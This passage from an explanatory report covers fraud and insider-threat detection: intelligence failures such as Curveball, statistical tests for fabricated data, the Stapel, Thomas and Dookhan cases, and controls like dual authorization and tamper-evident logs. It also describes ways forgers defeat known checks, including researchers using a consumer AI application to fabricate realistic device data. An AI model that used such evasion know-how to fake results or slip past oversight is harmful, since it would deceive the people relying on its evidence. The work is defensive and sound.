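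The CIA's inspector general recommended that Deutch hold 12 people responsible, 11 of whom had retired. Deutch reprimanded the one still employed and said he would have dismissed two of the others. Three former directors protested that they could not have known that Moscow controlled the agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. They may well have been right, since leaving a warning out of a report also hides it from the managers who read the report.

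### Curveball

Doubts about the Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball went further up the CIA but still did not reach the official who most needed to hear them. Curveball, a chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, investigators found no evidence of such laboratories. In its 2005 report, a US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction traced what had gone wrong.

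The German intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to let the CIA do so. It passed its results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collected information from human sources. The Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to validate him. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that judging the source was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, not whether he had worked where he claimed or why he was talking.

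The first doubts were fairly weak. In May 2000 an American official who met Curveball noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that the service was inclined to believe much of what he said.

Satellite images provided better evidence. By 2001 two foreign services had noticed in them a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. CIA analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. They also attributed missing evidence to Iraqi deception, much as Angleton had explained away evidence that a defector was genuine.

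In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the German service. By the division chief's account, the German said that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that his service would deny this if pressed. The division chief passed the warning on, but considered it "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had other sources on the mobile laboratories.

One of his subordinates, a group chief, argued at a meeting on 19 December that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that Curveball's reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The meeting had been called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the deputy director. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and his draft summary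 listed the reasons to believe Curveball and played down the objections.

The group chief also took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations. By her account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he told her that judgments about Curveball "should be made by analysts". This sent the question back to the people defending Curveball. The National Security Archive reports that the Germans refused to certify his information or release transcripts of his interviews.

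The division chief said that in late January 2003 he warned McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin said he had "absolutely no recall" of such a discussion, and that he would have kept the material out of the coming speech if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. Two colleagues remembered the division chief telling them about the conversation afterwards. Their accounts make it more likely that the two men spoke, but not that the warning was clear. The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA.

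On 5 February Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations Security Council. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

Even after the war, the CIA was slow to give up on Curveball. Investigators learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said it began the secret programme. Travel records showed that he had been abroad during a fatal 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted the commission's finding that officials worried how an admission would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders had their offices. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004. It thought he had fabricated them to obtain asylum and found no sign that anyone had directed him.

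### The notice that stayed in a separate file

Curveball's story looked stronger because a second informant, associated with an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had also described mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that the second informant was a fabricator, but it did not recall his earlier report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his, which was not always obvious from the text.

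By July analysts were using the report again. It contributed to the intelligence agencies' main assessment of Iraqi weapons in October 2002 and then to Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise it contained the fabricator's claim.

### Grading the source and the information

The October assessment described Curveball as "deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. The phrase apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would take it as a judgement about the man. The Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, is meant to prevent this confusion. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

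| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Officers are supposed to assign the two grades independently, because an unreliable source can supply a confirmed fact (E1) and a trusted one can pass on something improbable (A5). The Americans had no access to Curveball, so they could reasonably have graded him F and given his story a separate number.

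People find it hard to grade a source's reliability (the letter) separately from the information's credibility (the number). Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 1968 study in which users mostly assigned matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. Later research suggested that they were using the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility. If so, the number partly repeats the letter, and a reader who treats the two as separate evidence will be overconfident.

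People also interpret the grades inconsistently. In a 1975 study, Samet gave US army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. He also asked them to assign a probability to each combination of grades. In a third of cases, their answers to the two tasks conflicted or were ambiguous.

Kelly and colleagues asked 74 British and Canadian intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to judge information from its grades alone, and repeated most of the questions to measure consistency. The analysts were least consistent when the two grades matched, whereas an earlier experiment had found people less consistent when the grades conflicted. The researchers suspect that the earlier result came from the formula used to score inconsistency, so neither finding is a sound basis for redesigning the system.

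Participants in both groups used both grades, but when asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts gave more weight to the letter, which describes the source. They rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information, but showed no such preference between less extreme pairs. The experiments did not test whether the grades would still influence someone reading a detailed and persuasive report.

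Even consistent grading would not expose a careful double agent, because the letter grade depends largely on a source's record. An agent like GTPROLOGUE, who supplies accurate information on the KGB's behalf, can earn a high grade. Readers therefore need a separate warning about possible hostile control.

### Rules that agencies have adopted

The CIA already required reports to carry a warning about doubts over their source before 1995, but the rule was not enough. The Customer Review Process added a check by people outside the division that ran the agents.

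After the Curveball affair, the Defense HUMINT Service began reissuing earlier reports from sources found to be fabricators, with the fabrication or recall notice attached electronically. In 2005 the CIA's director was also working on procedures to link original reports to later notices and corrections across the intelligence agencies. But the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which assessments and briefings had relied on which sources, so they could withdraw a report and leave conclusions based on it in circulation.

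### Rules a safety team could add

The following suggestions are inferences from these cases, and none of the studies above tested them.

A safety team could give every piece of evidence a source status, such as "independently checked", "not yet checked", "in doubt" or "withdrawn", with a date and a reason. Anyone summarising the evidence would have to include its status. The status should describe what the reader can rely on without accusing anyone. "Awaiting an independent repeat" is enough to stop a manager relying on a technician's result, and does less harm than an accusation would if the technician is innocent. If the technician may be guilty, the team can restrict who sees the status to avoid alerting them.

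The team should also keep a list of the decisions that depend on each result. When a source's status changes, somebody can ask the people who made those decisions whether the decisions still hold without the evidence. It is better to ask this before deciding. In December 2002, McLaughlin's assistant recognised that without Curveball the case for mobile laboratories would rest on one other human source and little else. If the assistant had put that in his summary, McLaughlin could have seen how much the case depended on Curveball.

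Anyone who doubts a source should be able to reach the decision-maker without going through the source's sponsor, meaning whoever recruited the source or has built an argument on its reports. The sponsor should be able to reply to the doubt but not to block it. The decision-maker should receive the doubt in the doubter's own words, in a tamper-evident record, and answer it in writing. At the CIA, McLaughlin would then have received the group chief's objections directly instead of through his assistant's summary.

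People would also use such a route to report many weak doubts, such as those based on a source's hangover. To keep it useful, the team could ask each doubter what evidence would help settle the matter. In Curveball's case, one useful test was to ask him about the wall in the satellite images. CIA interviewers finally did so in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall.

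## Finding fabricated or altered data in the results themselves

A safety team that cannot question a source can still examine the data they supply. Real measurements vary in ways that people find hard to imitate, and statisticians have developed tests that detect some fabricated data. These tests have exposed several prolific frauds in science, but they also flag honest work and miss much of what a careful insider could do.

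### What invented numbers look like

People who make up results tend to make them too regular. In the 1930s the statistician R.A. Fisher reanalysed Gregor Mendel's records of pea breeding and found that they matched Mendel's theory more closely than chance should allow. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting* (2014) quotes the statistician Richard Gill on Fisher's method. Fisher tested whether the data fitted the theory too well, rather than too badly as is usual, and combined the results from many experiments because a single very good fit may be luck.

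Forgers also reuse numbers. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table from a retracted psychology paper in which 15 of the 32 cells are duplicates. Genuine results often coincide too when they are heavily rounded, so an analyst needs a genuine table with the same rounding for comparison.

Someone who invents data one column at a time may forget that related columns should rise and fall together. Data Colada, a blog whose writers investigate suspect research, examined one dataset in which people's ratings of shame and embarrassment had a correlation of −0.27, although people who report more of one normally report more of the other. An analyst could check a foundry's records in the same way, to see whether the harder steel samples were also the stronger ones.

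Some reported averages are arithmetically impossible. If 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.04. An average of 6.98 cannot occur, because 174/25 is 6.96 and 175/25 is 7.00. The test for such averages is called GRIM. Crone and Green (2025) explain in *Tools of the data detective* that it stops working with more than about 100 people, because nearly any two-decimal average is then possible. When GRIM's inventors tried it on psychology articles, around half contained at least one impossible average, though most of these were presumably honest mistakes.

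### A test on final digits

Suppose a technician records the thickness of 200 panels to the nearest 0.01mm, and the panels really vary by several tenths of a millimetre. The final digit should then be close to random, and each digit should appear about 20 times. Someone inventing the readings might avoid 0 and 5, which look rounded, and produce counts like these:

| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
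|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 11 | 18 | 22 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 14 |

A chi-square test measures how far the counts are from 20. For each digit, the analyst subtracts 20 from the count, squares the difference and divides by 20. The digit 7 contributes 11²/20, or 6.05, and all ten digits together give 19.8. An honest technician's readings would give a total of at least 19.8 about 2% of the time, so a team that tested 50 honest technicians should expect one of them to have a total that high.

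The 2% is the chance that an honest technician would score at least 19.8, not the chance that this technician is honest. If half of all fabricators would score that high, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 2%, or 25. If 1 technician in 1,000 fabricates readings, the score raises the odds that this one did from 1:999 to 25:999, or about 1 chance in 41. That would justify asking for the original records, but not much more.

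The test can also go badly wrong when its assumptions fail. If an honest technician rounds a quarter of her readings to the nearest 0 or 5, those digits will each appear about 40 times and the others about 15 times. Her score will be 50, which random digits would produce less than once in a million tries, so she will look far guiltier than the fabricator. A gauge that displays only even digits would also raise the score, as would panels so uniform that every thickness falls between 10.01mm and 10.05mm. Repeated readings of one panel violate the test's assumption that readings are independent, and with fewer than about 50 readings the chi-square calculation becomes unreliable. Comparing the technician with colleagues who use the same gauge on the same product avoids some of these mistakes.

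Auditors often test first digits instead. Under the Newcomb-Benford law, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit *a* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*a*), so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. The law suits figures that range from single units to many thousands, such as invoice amounts, but not strength test results, nearly all of which may start with the same digit.

*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared 28 datasets that psychologists were asked to invent for a well-known experiment with 21 that were presumably genuine. Digit analysis did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Tests of variation, correlations between measurements and implausibly large effects did fairly well or better.

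### Carlisle and the Fujii trials

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, tested the variation in the work of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who had published well over 100 clinical trials. When a trial assigns patients to two groups by lot, the groups' average ages and weights differ slightly by chance, and the typical size of the difference can be calculated. With 50 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 10 years in their ages, the typical difference between the average ages is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years. The averages will fall within three months of each other only about one time in ten. A forger who doesn't know this may make the groups match too closely on age, weight and everything else, in one trial after another.

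Carlisle published his first analysis in 2012. He and his colleagues later found that the method was inaccurate when papers reported averages imprecisely, so they used computer simulations to compare 158 of Fujii's trials with 329 by other authors. In the simulations, 60 of Fujii's trials had baseline figures that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, when only one or two such trials would be expected. The original method had flagged 86, so the correction cleared almost a third of those trials at that threshold, but the probability of the whole set arising by chance was still below 1 in 10¹⁶. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* (2019) credits the method with the retraction of 183 of Fujii's papers.

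In 2017 Carlisle extended the search to 5,087 trials in eight journals. He looked for groups that differed too much as well as groups that matched too well (Retraction Watch, 2017). Pharmaceutical Manufacturer reported that 794 trials fell in the most extreme tenth of the expected distribution, compared with about 509 expected by chance. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), he flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials at a much stricter threshold. That is roughly 80 trials, compared with about one expected by chance.

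Innocent causes other than chance can also make a trial look odd. Tall patients tend to be heavy, so a method that counts height and weight as independent evidence will exaggerate how odd a trial is. An author who labels a standard error as a standard deviation makes ordinary groups look very different. Carlisle's case against Fujii was much stronger than his case against any single trial in the 2017 search, because the same oddity recurred across Fujii's work and was absent from other people's.

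*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) describes a survey of 167 trials in spine journals. The survey treated a trial as potentially suspect if its probability was below 0.05 or above 0.95. These thresholds would flag about one honest trial in ten, or about 17 of the 167 if all were honest.

### Simonsohn and the matching standard deviations

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, identified two fabricators from the summary figures in their papers. One was Lawrence Sanna, who claimed that being higher up makes people behave more generously. In real data, the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, varies from group to group. Sanna's groups had almost identical standard deviations, even though their average scores differed a lot.

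Simonsohn simulated the experiments 100,000 times and counted how often the standard deviations were at least as similar to each other as the published ones. Based on Crone and Green's figures, this happened about 15 times for Sanna's paper and 21 times for a paper by Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist in Rotterdam.

These numbers are not conclusive on their own, because psychologists publish thousands of papers, and anyone who picks out the strangest will find a few honest ones with very unlikely figures. Simonsohn therefore compared the suspect papers with similar studies by other authors and obtained the raw data. In *Just Post It* (2013) he reported that the raw data ruled out innocent explanations such as reporting errors, revealed further signs of fabrication and contradicted one suspect's account of his results.

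Sanna left his post, and journals retracted five of his papers. Smeesters resigned and admitted leaving out data to get the results he wanted, which he said was common practice in his field.

### Finding a fraudulent clinic among sixty

Sponsors of large clinical trials compare the data from each hospital or clinic with the data from all the others, a practice called central statistical monitoring. The ESPS2 stroke-prevention trial, which ran from 1989 to 1995, is an unusually good test of this practice. One of its 60 centres enrolled 438 patients, most of whom never received the drugs.

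de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, gave the trial's database to analysts who did not know which centre had committed the fraud or how. Their software ran 838 tests on each centre and combined the results into a single score. It flagged five centres, and the fraudulent one ranked second. Its patients' pulse rates, blood pressures and laboratory results varied far too little, both from one patient to the next and from one visit to the next. The centre had also reported no minor side effects at all.

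The highest-ranking centre ranked there because it had enrolled older and sicker patients. If the other three were also honest, the software wrongly flagged 4 of 59 honest centres, or about 7%, and only one flag in five was correct.

The researchers then reran the analysis on the data available at earlier dates. The software would have flagged the fraudulent centre by May 1991, when about a quarter of its data had arrived. The trial's own staff became suspicious around June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. But the researchers worked from a cleaned-up database, and several of them were employees of CluePoints, a statistical monitoring company. Even with the software, confirming the fraud would have required the blood tests that showed drug levels incompatible with the prescribed doses. Later tests indicated that all the centre's blood samples were mixtures taken from a few individuals.

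Another team, led by van den Bor, looked for the same centre using only data collected before treatment began. According to *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, some versions of the team's method identified the centre every time while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. The median false-positive rate was below 10% in every scenario. The figures are encouraging, but they come from one fraud whose location was already public, and researchers can overestimate a method when they know which version found the right answer.

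*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 papers on such methods. Only some used data with known frauds, which researchers need to calculate a detection rate. The others flagged unusual data and left experts to find the cause.

Central monitoring also needs enough honest centres for comparison. De Viron and colleagues recommend at least five and warn that the method may fail if more than 20% of the data share the same fault. A safety team that gets all its fire tests from one laboratory can't use the method to check that laboratory.

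### Detection rates for other tests

*Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026) tests a simpler check, which compares the spread of results in the treated group with the spread in the control group. The paper simulates diabetes trials in which a cheat replaced the treated group's worst results with copies of its best one.

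| Share of treated group's results replaced | Detected with 20 patients per group | Detected with 250 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 89.8% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 85.4% |

In honest trials under ordinary conditions, the check raised false alarms in about 6 to 10% of the small trials and 1% or fewer of the large ones. Its alarms are therefore most trustworthy in large trials, but it also misses most of the cheating there. Few insiders would need to replace half of their results, let alone 90%.

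When Hujoel and Hujoel applied the check to 226 real trials, it flagged 19, or about 8%. Many of these could be false alarms, since the flagged trials tended to be small. Eighteen of the 19 had at least one other problem, but the most common was an unsuitable or unstated statistical test, which is weak evidence of fraud.

*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar unretracted articles. A test for unnatural patterns in the reported probabilities flagged none of the retracted articles and 3% of the others. GRIM, which checks whether reported averages are mathematically possible, barely distinguished the two groups. Of the averages it could check, 2.0% were impossible in the retracted articles and 1.5% in the comparison articles, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The retracted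 articles also contained fewer errors in their reported statistics, perhaps because fabricators take more care.

The size of the claimed effect was a better clue. The median effect was 0.95 standard deviations in retracted articles and 0.57 in the others. In 19 of the 36 retracted articles with enough data to test individually, the claimed effects were significantly larger than those in their comparison articles. Crone's figures don't show how often an honest article would fail the same test, and they cover only fabricators who were caught. Even so, a safety team has reason to look harder at a result that is much better than anyone else's. That scrutiny may also fall on honest inventors whose results are better because their product is better.

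### Stapel's private datasets

Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, gave his colleagues fabricated data for years. Univers, the university's magazine, described how he would work out a hypothesis with a young researcher. He would then claim to collect the data himself, without supervision, and hand over a dataset that nearly always supported the hypothesis. Students and co-authors wrote up the data without having seen anyone collect it.

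Some of them noticed that his results were too perfect. In late August 2011, according to Scientific American, three young researchers under his supervision reported irregularities to the head of the social psychology department. Crone and Green mention large numbers of duplicated rows in the data. This was a statistical pattern, but outsiders who saw only the published papers would have had trouble finding it. The three took a considerable risk in accusing a celebrated professor who was also their dean.

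Three university committees investigated Stapel and published their final report, *Flawed science*, in 2012. Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, later reported that 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Ten doctoral dissertations were also at least partly fraudulent. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, *Flawed science* noted that "virtually nothing" of the impossibilities and peculiarities it described had attracted notice. The main warning sign was that a senior professor ran all the experiments himself and nobody else saw them, which his colleagues could have noticed without statistics.

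### Thomas's steel tests

Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, later owned by Bradken. The foundry made steel castings for the hulls of US Navy submarines, and her laboratory tested whether the steel was strong and tough enough to survive a collision. Over 32 years she falsified results for steel destined for 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Her plea agreement, reported in The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*, covers at least 240 batches, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy.

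In May 2017 a laboratory employee discovered that somebody had altered Thomas's test cards and that her records were inconsistent. The employee had access to the cards, whereas the Navy had received only the final results based on them. The Kent Reporter says there is no evidence that the company's managers knew about the fraud before 2017.

The Navy might have struggled to find the fraud from the results alone. A metallurgist who raises failing results just enough to pass creates a cluster of results slightly above the pass mark and a gap below it. But an honest foundry that scraps its weak steel also delivers only passing results, so its customers see the same gap. To tell the two apart, an analyst would also need the results for the scrapped steel. Test records for hundreds of difficult castings would be suspicious if they included no failures.

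Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud and received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The judge attributed her crime to pride, according to the Peninsula Daily News (2022). Nothing in these accounts suggests that an outsider directed her. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the Department of Justice's claims. According to Fox News' *Washington woman who falsified test results on Navy sub parts*, the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts, although no one alleged that a hull had failed.

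### Deceptions that leave few traces

If an insider copies a complete set of readings from a good product and files it under a bad product's name, the data will pass every test described above, because real readings have natural variation, natural digits and the right correlations. To detect the copy, an analyst would have to find the original set, which is possible only if the team keeps old files and compares new ones with them. Adding a small random amount to each reading would defeat a simple search for duplicates.

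Selective reporting is even harder to detect, since every number in the report may be true. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes a check on 67 trials in leading medical journals. Individual trials reported between 25% and 96% of the main outcomes their researchers had promised to measure, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without disclosing them. The investigators could detect this because the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Without a plan or a count of the runs, a reader cannot know what is missing. A biased choice of test, or a rigged test like Celotex's, leaves no statistical trace.

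A forger who knows which test to expect can also prepare for it. Carlisle's method is public, so anyone can generate baseline groups that differ by the right amount. AI has made this kind of forgery easier for people who can't program. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (Frolov and Kravchenko, 2026) describes how the two researchers used a standard ChatGPT application to invent measurements of a quantum computing device, with four plots that could plausibly have come from a single sample. They also altered a narrow strip of a real dataset so that it appeared to support a major discovery. To imitate the noise of a common laboratory amplifier, they had the application generate a new signal with exactly the same mix of frequencies as a real recording, so a check on those frequencies would find no difference.

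Detection software is also weaker against careful forgeries. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a detector for fabricated tables of results, tested on 1,012 human-written papers and 976 fabricated ones. The detector was better at spotting tables from simple prompts than tables from a more elaborate system for generating whole papers. GPT-4o, now an old model, produced the forgeries, so they may have been easier to spot than forgeries from current models.

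### What raw records add

A forger can fairly easily make a page of averages pass a test, but inventing all the records that should lie behind it is much more work. Frolov and Kravchenko point out that a months-long experiment leaves thousands of files, with timestamps, temperatures, instrument settings and abandoned attempts, which all have to agree. The application they used did not stay consistent with its own earlier changes over a long series. They doubt that statistical tests will be enough, so they recommend that researchers share large volumes of original data. Their advice is sound for now, but newer AI systems may be more consistent, and a skilled programmer could already write a simulation that produces all the files together.

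Raw records have exposed problems that were not visible in published summaries. *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* (2026), a review of ways to induce labour, looked for patient-level data from 22 trials and got it for eight. It excluded three of the eight after finding problems, such as duplicated rows, that the trials' authors did not explain. The editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and judged that 44% of them contained false data. This is far above the 1.6% that Carlisle flagged from published baseline figures, though one journal's submissions can't establish the rate for medicine as a whole.

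Original records can also clear an honest person. If the technician whose readings end too often in 0 or 5 has the gauge's electronic log, an analyst can see that she rounded real readings. Gill used Simonsohn's techniques on another disputed psychology paper and found its results too good to be true. But he concluded in *The Smeesters affair* that one could only guess at the reason without the experimental plan, the original data and the laboratory's log books.

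When investigators asked Smeesters for his original data, he said he had lost it when a home computer failed. Honest researchers lose files too, so the loss proved little. A safety team can avoid this problem by collecting the instrument files on the day of the test, before anyone has a reason to get rid of them.

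## Dividing control over the evidence: access limits, repeat tests and planted cases

When a safety team collects the instrument files on the day of a test, the person who ran the test can no longer quietly change them. Organisations further limit each person's control by dividing a test among several people. Someone who wants to file a false report then needs an accomplice or risks a colleague contradicting it.

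*Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear facilities, lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One may be enough, since a headquarters manager who seldom enters the plant might still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders can also choose when to act, and can falsify records to hide a series of small thefts. According to the guidance, a non-violent insider can be expected to accept some risk of detection, but will probably stop if the chance of being identified is high. So a control that links each result to a named person may deter some insiders even if it catches nobody.

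### Splitting the work

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both produce a result and approve it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set people's access to match. The organisation decides which duties those are, but the catalogue does say that security staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits.

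For a fire test, one person could choose the specimen, another build the rig, a third run the burn and a fourth approve the report. Anyone who hid magnesium oxide boards in the rig would then have to get them past the person running the burn. Splitting the work this way takes more staff and time, and a small laboratory may not have four qualified people. It also fails if the approver sees only what the others chose to send.

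Least privilege means giving people only the access they need for their work. A technician needs to add readings, but not to alter last month's or to see which specimens the team plans to retest. The rule protects other people's results from her, though staff sometimes have to wait for permissions. It tends to weaken over time as people change jobs and keep their old access, or as managers give a helpful employee extra access. It doesn't prevent the technician from entering false readings from her own tests, since she needs that access to do her job.

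Under the two-person rule, which NIST calls dual authorization, an action goes ahead only if two authorised people approve it. If 1 employee in 1,000 is compromised, two employees picked at random will both be compromised about one time in a million. The real risk is higher, because an adversary who has recruited one of them can try to recruit the other, and a manager can pressure both. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. It also warns that waiting for a second approval in an emergency could endanger the public.

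Requiring two people to approve a test result protects it only if the second person examines the evidence, which a busy supervisor with 40 forms to sign may not do. Shared passwords are worse, because they let one employee supply both approvals. NIST tells organisations to allow shared accounts only under conditions set in advance, because nobody can tell afterwards who used the account.

### Reviewers chosen by lot, and plans fixed in advance

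An insider who knows who will review a report can cultivate that reviewer, or wait until a lenient one is on duty. Assigning reviewers at random makes both harder. If one reviewer in ten is an accomplice, a false report has a 10% chance of reaching him, and the chance that five false reports all reach him is 1 in 100,000. The drawback is that the best-qualified reviewer often won't get the report. Random assignment also fails if the insider can withdraw a report and resubmit it until it goes to a favorable reviewer, so the team should keep a record of every assignment.

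Rotating reviewers limits how long a corrupt pair can work together. It also brings in someone who isn't used to the oddities in a colleague's files, although a newcomer will miss some things an experienced reviewer would spot.

A plan fixed before testing sets out which specimens the laboratory will test, how many runs it will do, what counts as a pass and when it may discard a reading. If the safety team holds a dated copy, it can ask about any runs missing from the report. Tests produce surprises, so the plan has to allow for changes, and each change needs a date and a reason. The plan helps only if somebody compares the report with it. The medical researchers who left out outcomes they had promised to measure had registered their plans, and leading journals still published their papers. An insider who writes the plan can also choose a test that the product is sure to pass.

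### Logs that the producer cannot edit

NIST tells organisations to protect audit records, and the tools that create them, from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen staff if any of these happens. Its stronger options include writing the records to media that nobody can overwrite, storing them on a physically separate system, and requiring two people to approve any deletion.

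Cryptographic hashes can reveal tampering. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single reading produces a different string. If the laboratory's instrument sends the hash of each file to the safety team on the day of the test, the team can recalculate it a year later and see whether the file has changed. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes, and the last one will no longer match the team's copy.

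These methods preserve a false entry just as well as a true one. If a technician types in an invented thickness, the log will show only that she entered it and when. It is much better for the gauge to write to the log directly. The record will also be messier, because honest staff have to add corrections below their mistakes instead of overwriting them.

### Annie Dookhan's second signatures

The Hinton drug laboratory in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for the police, had many of these controls. It had a two-chemist rule, an evidence logbook, a locked safe, hand scanners, monthly audits and signed quality forms. But one of its chemists, Annie Dookhan, tampered with samples, and the state closed the laboratory in August 2012 after she admitted it. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014)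 found no evidence that any other chemist had knowingly helped her, even though the controls were supposed to prevent a chemist from tampering without an accomplice.

Under the two-chemist rule, a primary chemist did quick bench tests on a sample and wrote down what she thought it was. She dissolved a small portion in a vial and passed the vial and her preliminary finding to a second chemist. The second chemist analysed the contents with an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. If the two results disagreed, he sent the vial back to the primary chemist, who could do more tests or prepare a new vial.

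Whenever the instrument's result contradicted Dookhan's, the laboratory gave the vial back to her. She admitted that she sometimes tampered with it so that the next run would find the drug she had reported. The second chemist could then correctly identify what was in the vial even though it no longer matched what the police had seized. She would have found this much harder if he had taken his own portion from the sealed evidence and someone else had settled the disagreements.

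Dookhan sometimes forged a second signature when she needed one. In June 2011 an evidence officer entering results into the laboratory's database noticed that it had no record of anyone assigning the samples to Dookhan. She had taken 90 samples without signing for them. Managers saw blank lines in the paper logbook where the signatures should have been. By the next day somebody had filled in the lines with the initials of an evidence officer who had not been at work in between. The paper log was easy to alter, but the database still had no record of the assignments.

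Access to the evidence was also poorly controlled. Dookhan's key to the testing area also opened the evidence safe, as did every other chemist's key that investigators tried. Everyone who could switch off the alarm used the same code, so its records could not show who had switched it off.

The quality forms did not stop Dookhan either. In May 2011 she falsified four days of instrument checks and then signed the forms as their reviewer. Her director signed them too, without looking at the instrument's printouts, which showed that the checks had failed. Dookhan also signed off on her supervisor's audits of her own samples.

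### The warnings at Hinton

Dookhan's output was the most visible warning. These are the numbers of samples she tested as primary chemist:

| Period | Dookhan | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | average of 3,640 a year |
| 2005 | 8,777 | average of 3,640 a year |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

High output can be innocent, particularly if a chemist gets the easy samples. Marijuana is quick to test, and 525 of the 595 samples that another chemist tested in one busy month were marijuana. But Dookhan's 902 samples in March 2004 included 420 powders, which take longer. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2009 required chemists to testify about their results, everyone's output fell. Dookhan's soon recovered, even though she spent more than 200 hours in court in 2010.

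By contrast, her proportion of negative results was in the middle of the range for the laboratory's chemists, so comparing these proportions would not have singled her out.

The laboratory's supervisor, Charles Salemi, thought she was rushing to please people. In January 2010 he and a colleague audited a month of her paperwork, and also audited two other chemists so that she would not feel targeted. They found missing entries but considered them minor. One of the samples they audited had shown no cocaine in two instrument runs and then a very strong signal in a third, but they did not look at the printouts.

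Another chemist noticed that the second chemists were returning an unusual number of her vials because the results disagreed. The laboratory kept no record of these returns, so managers could not compare her count with other people's. One chemist began secretly counting the microscope slides she threw away, to see whether she was doing the tests at all. In the spring of 2011, two reported that she had forged their initials. Salemi took one of the forgeries as further evidence that she was rushing.

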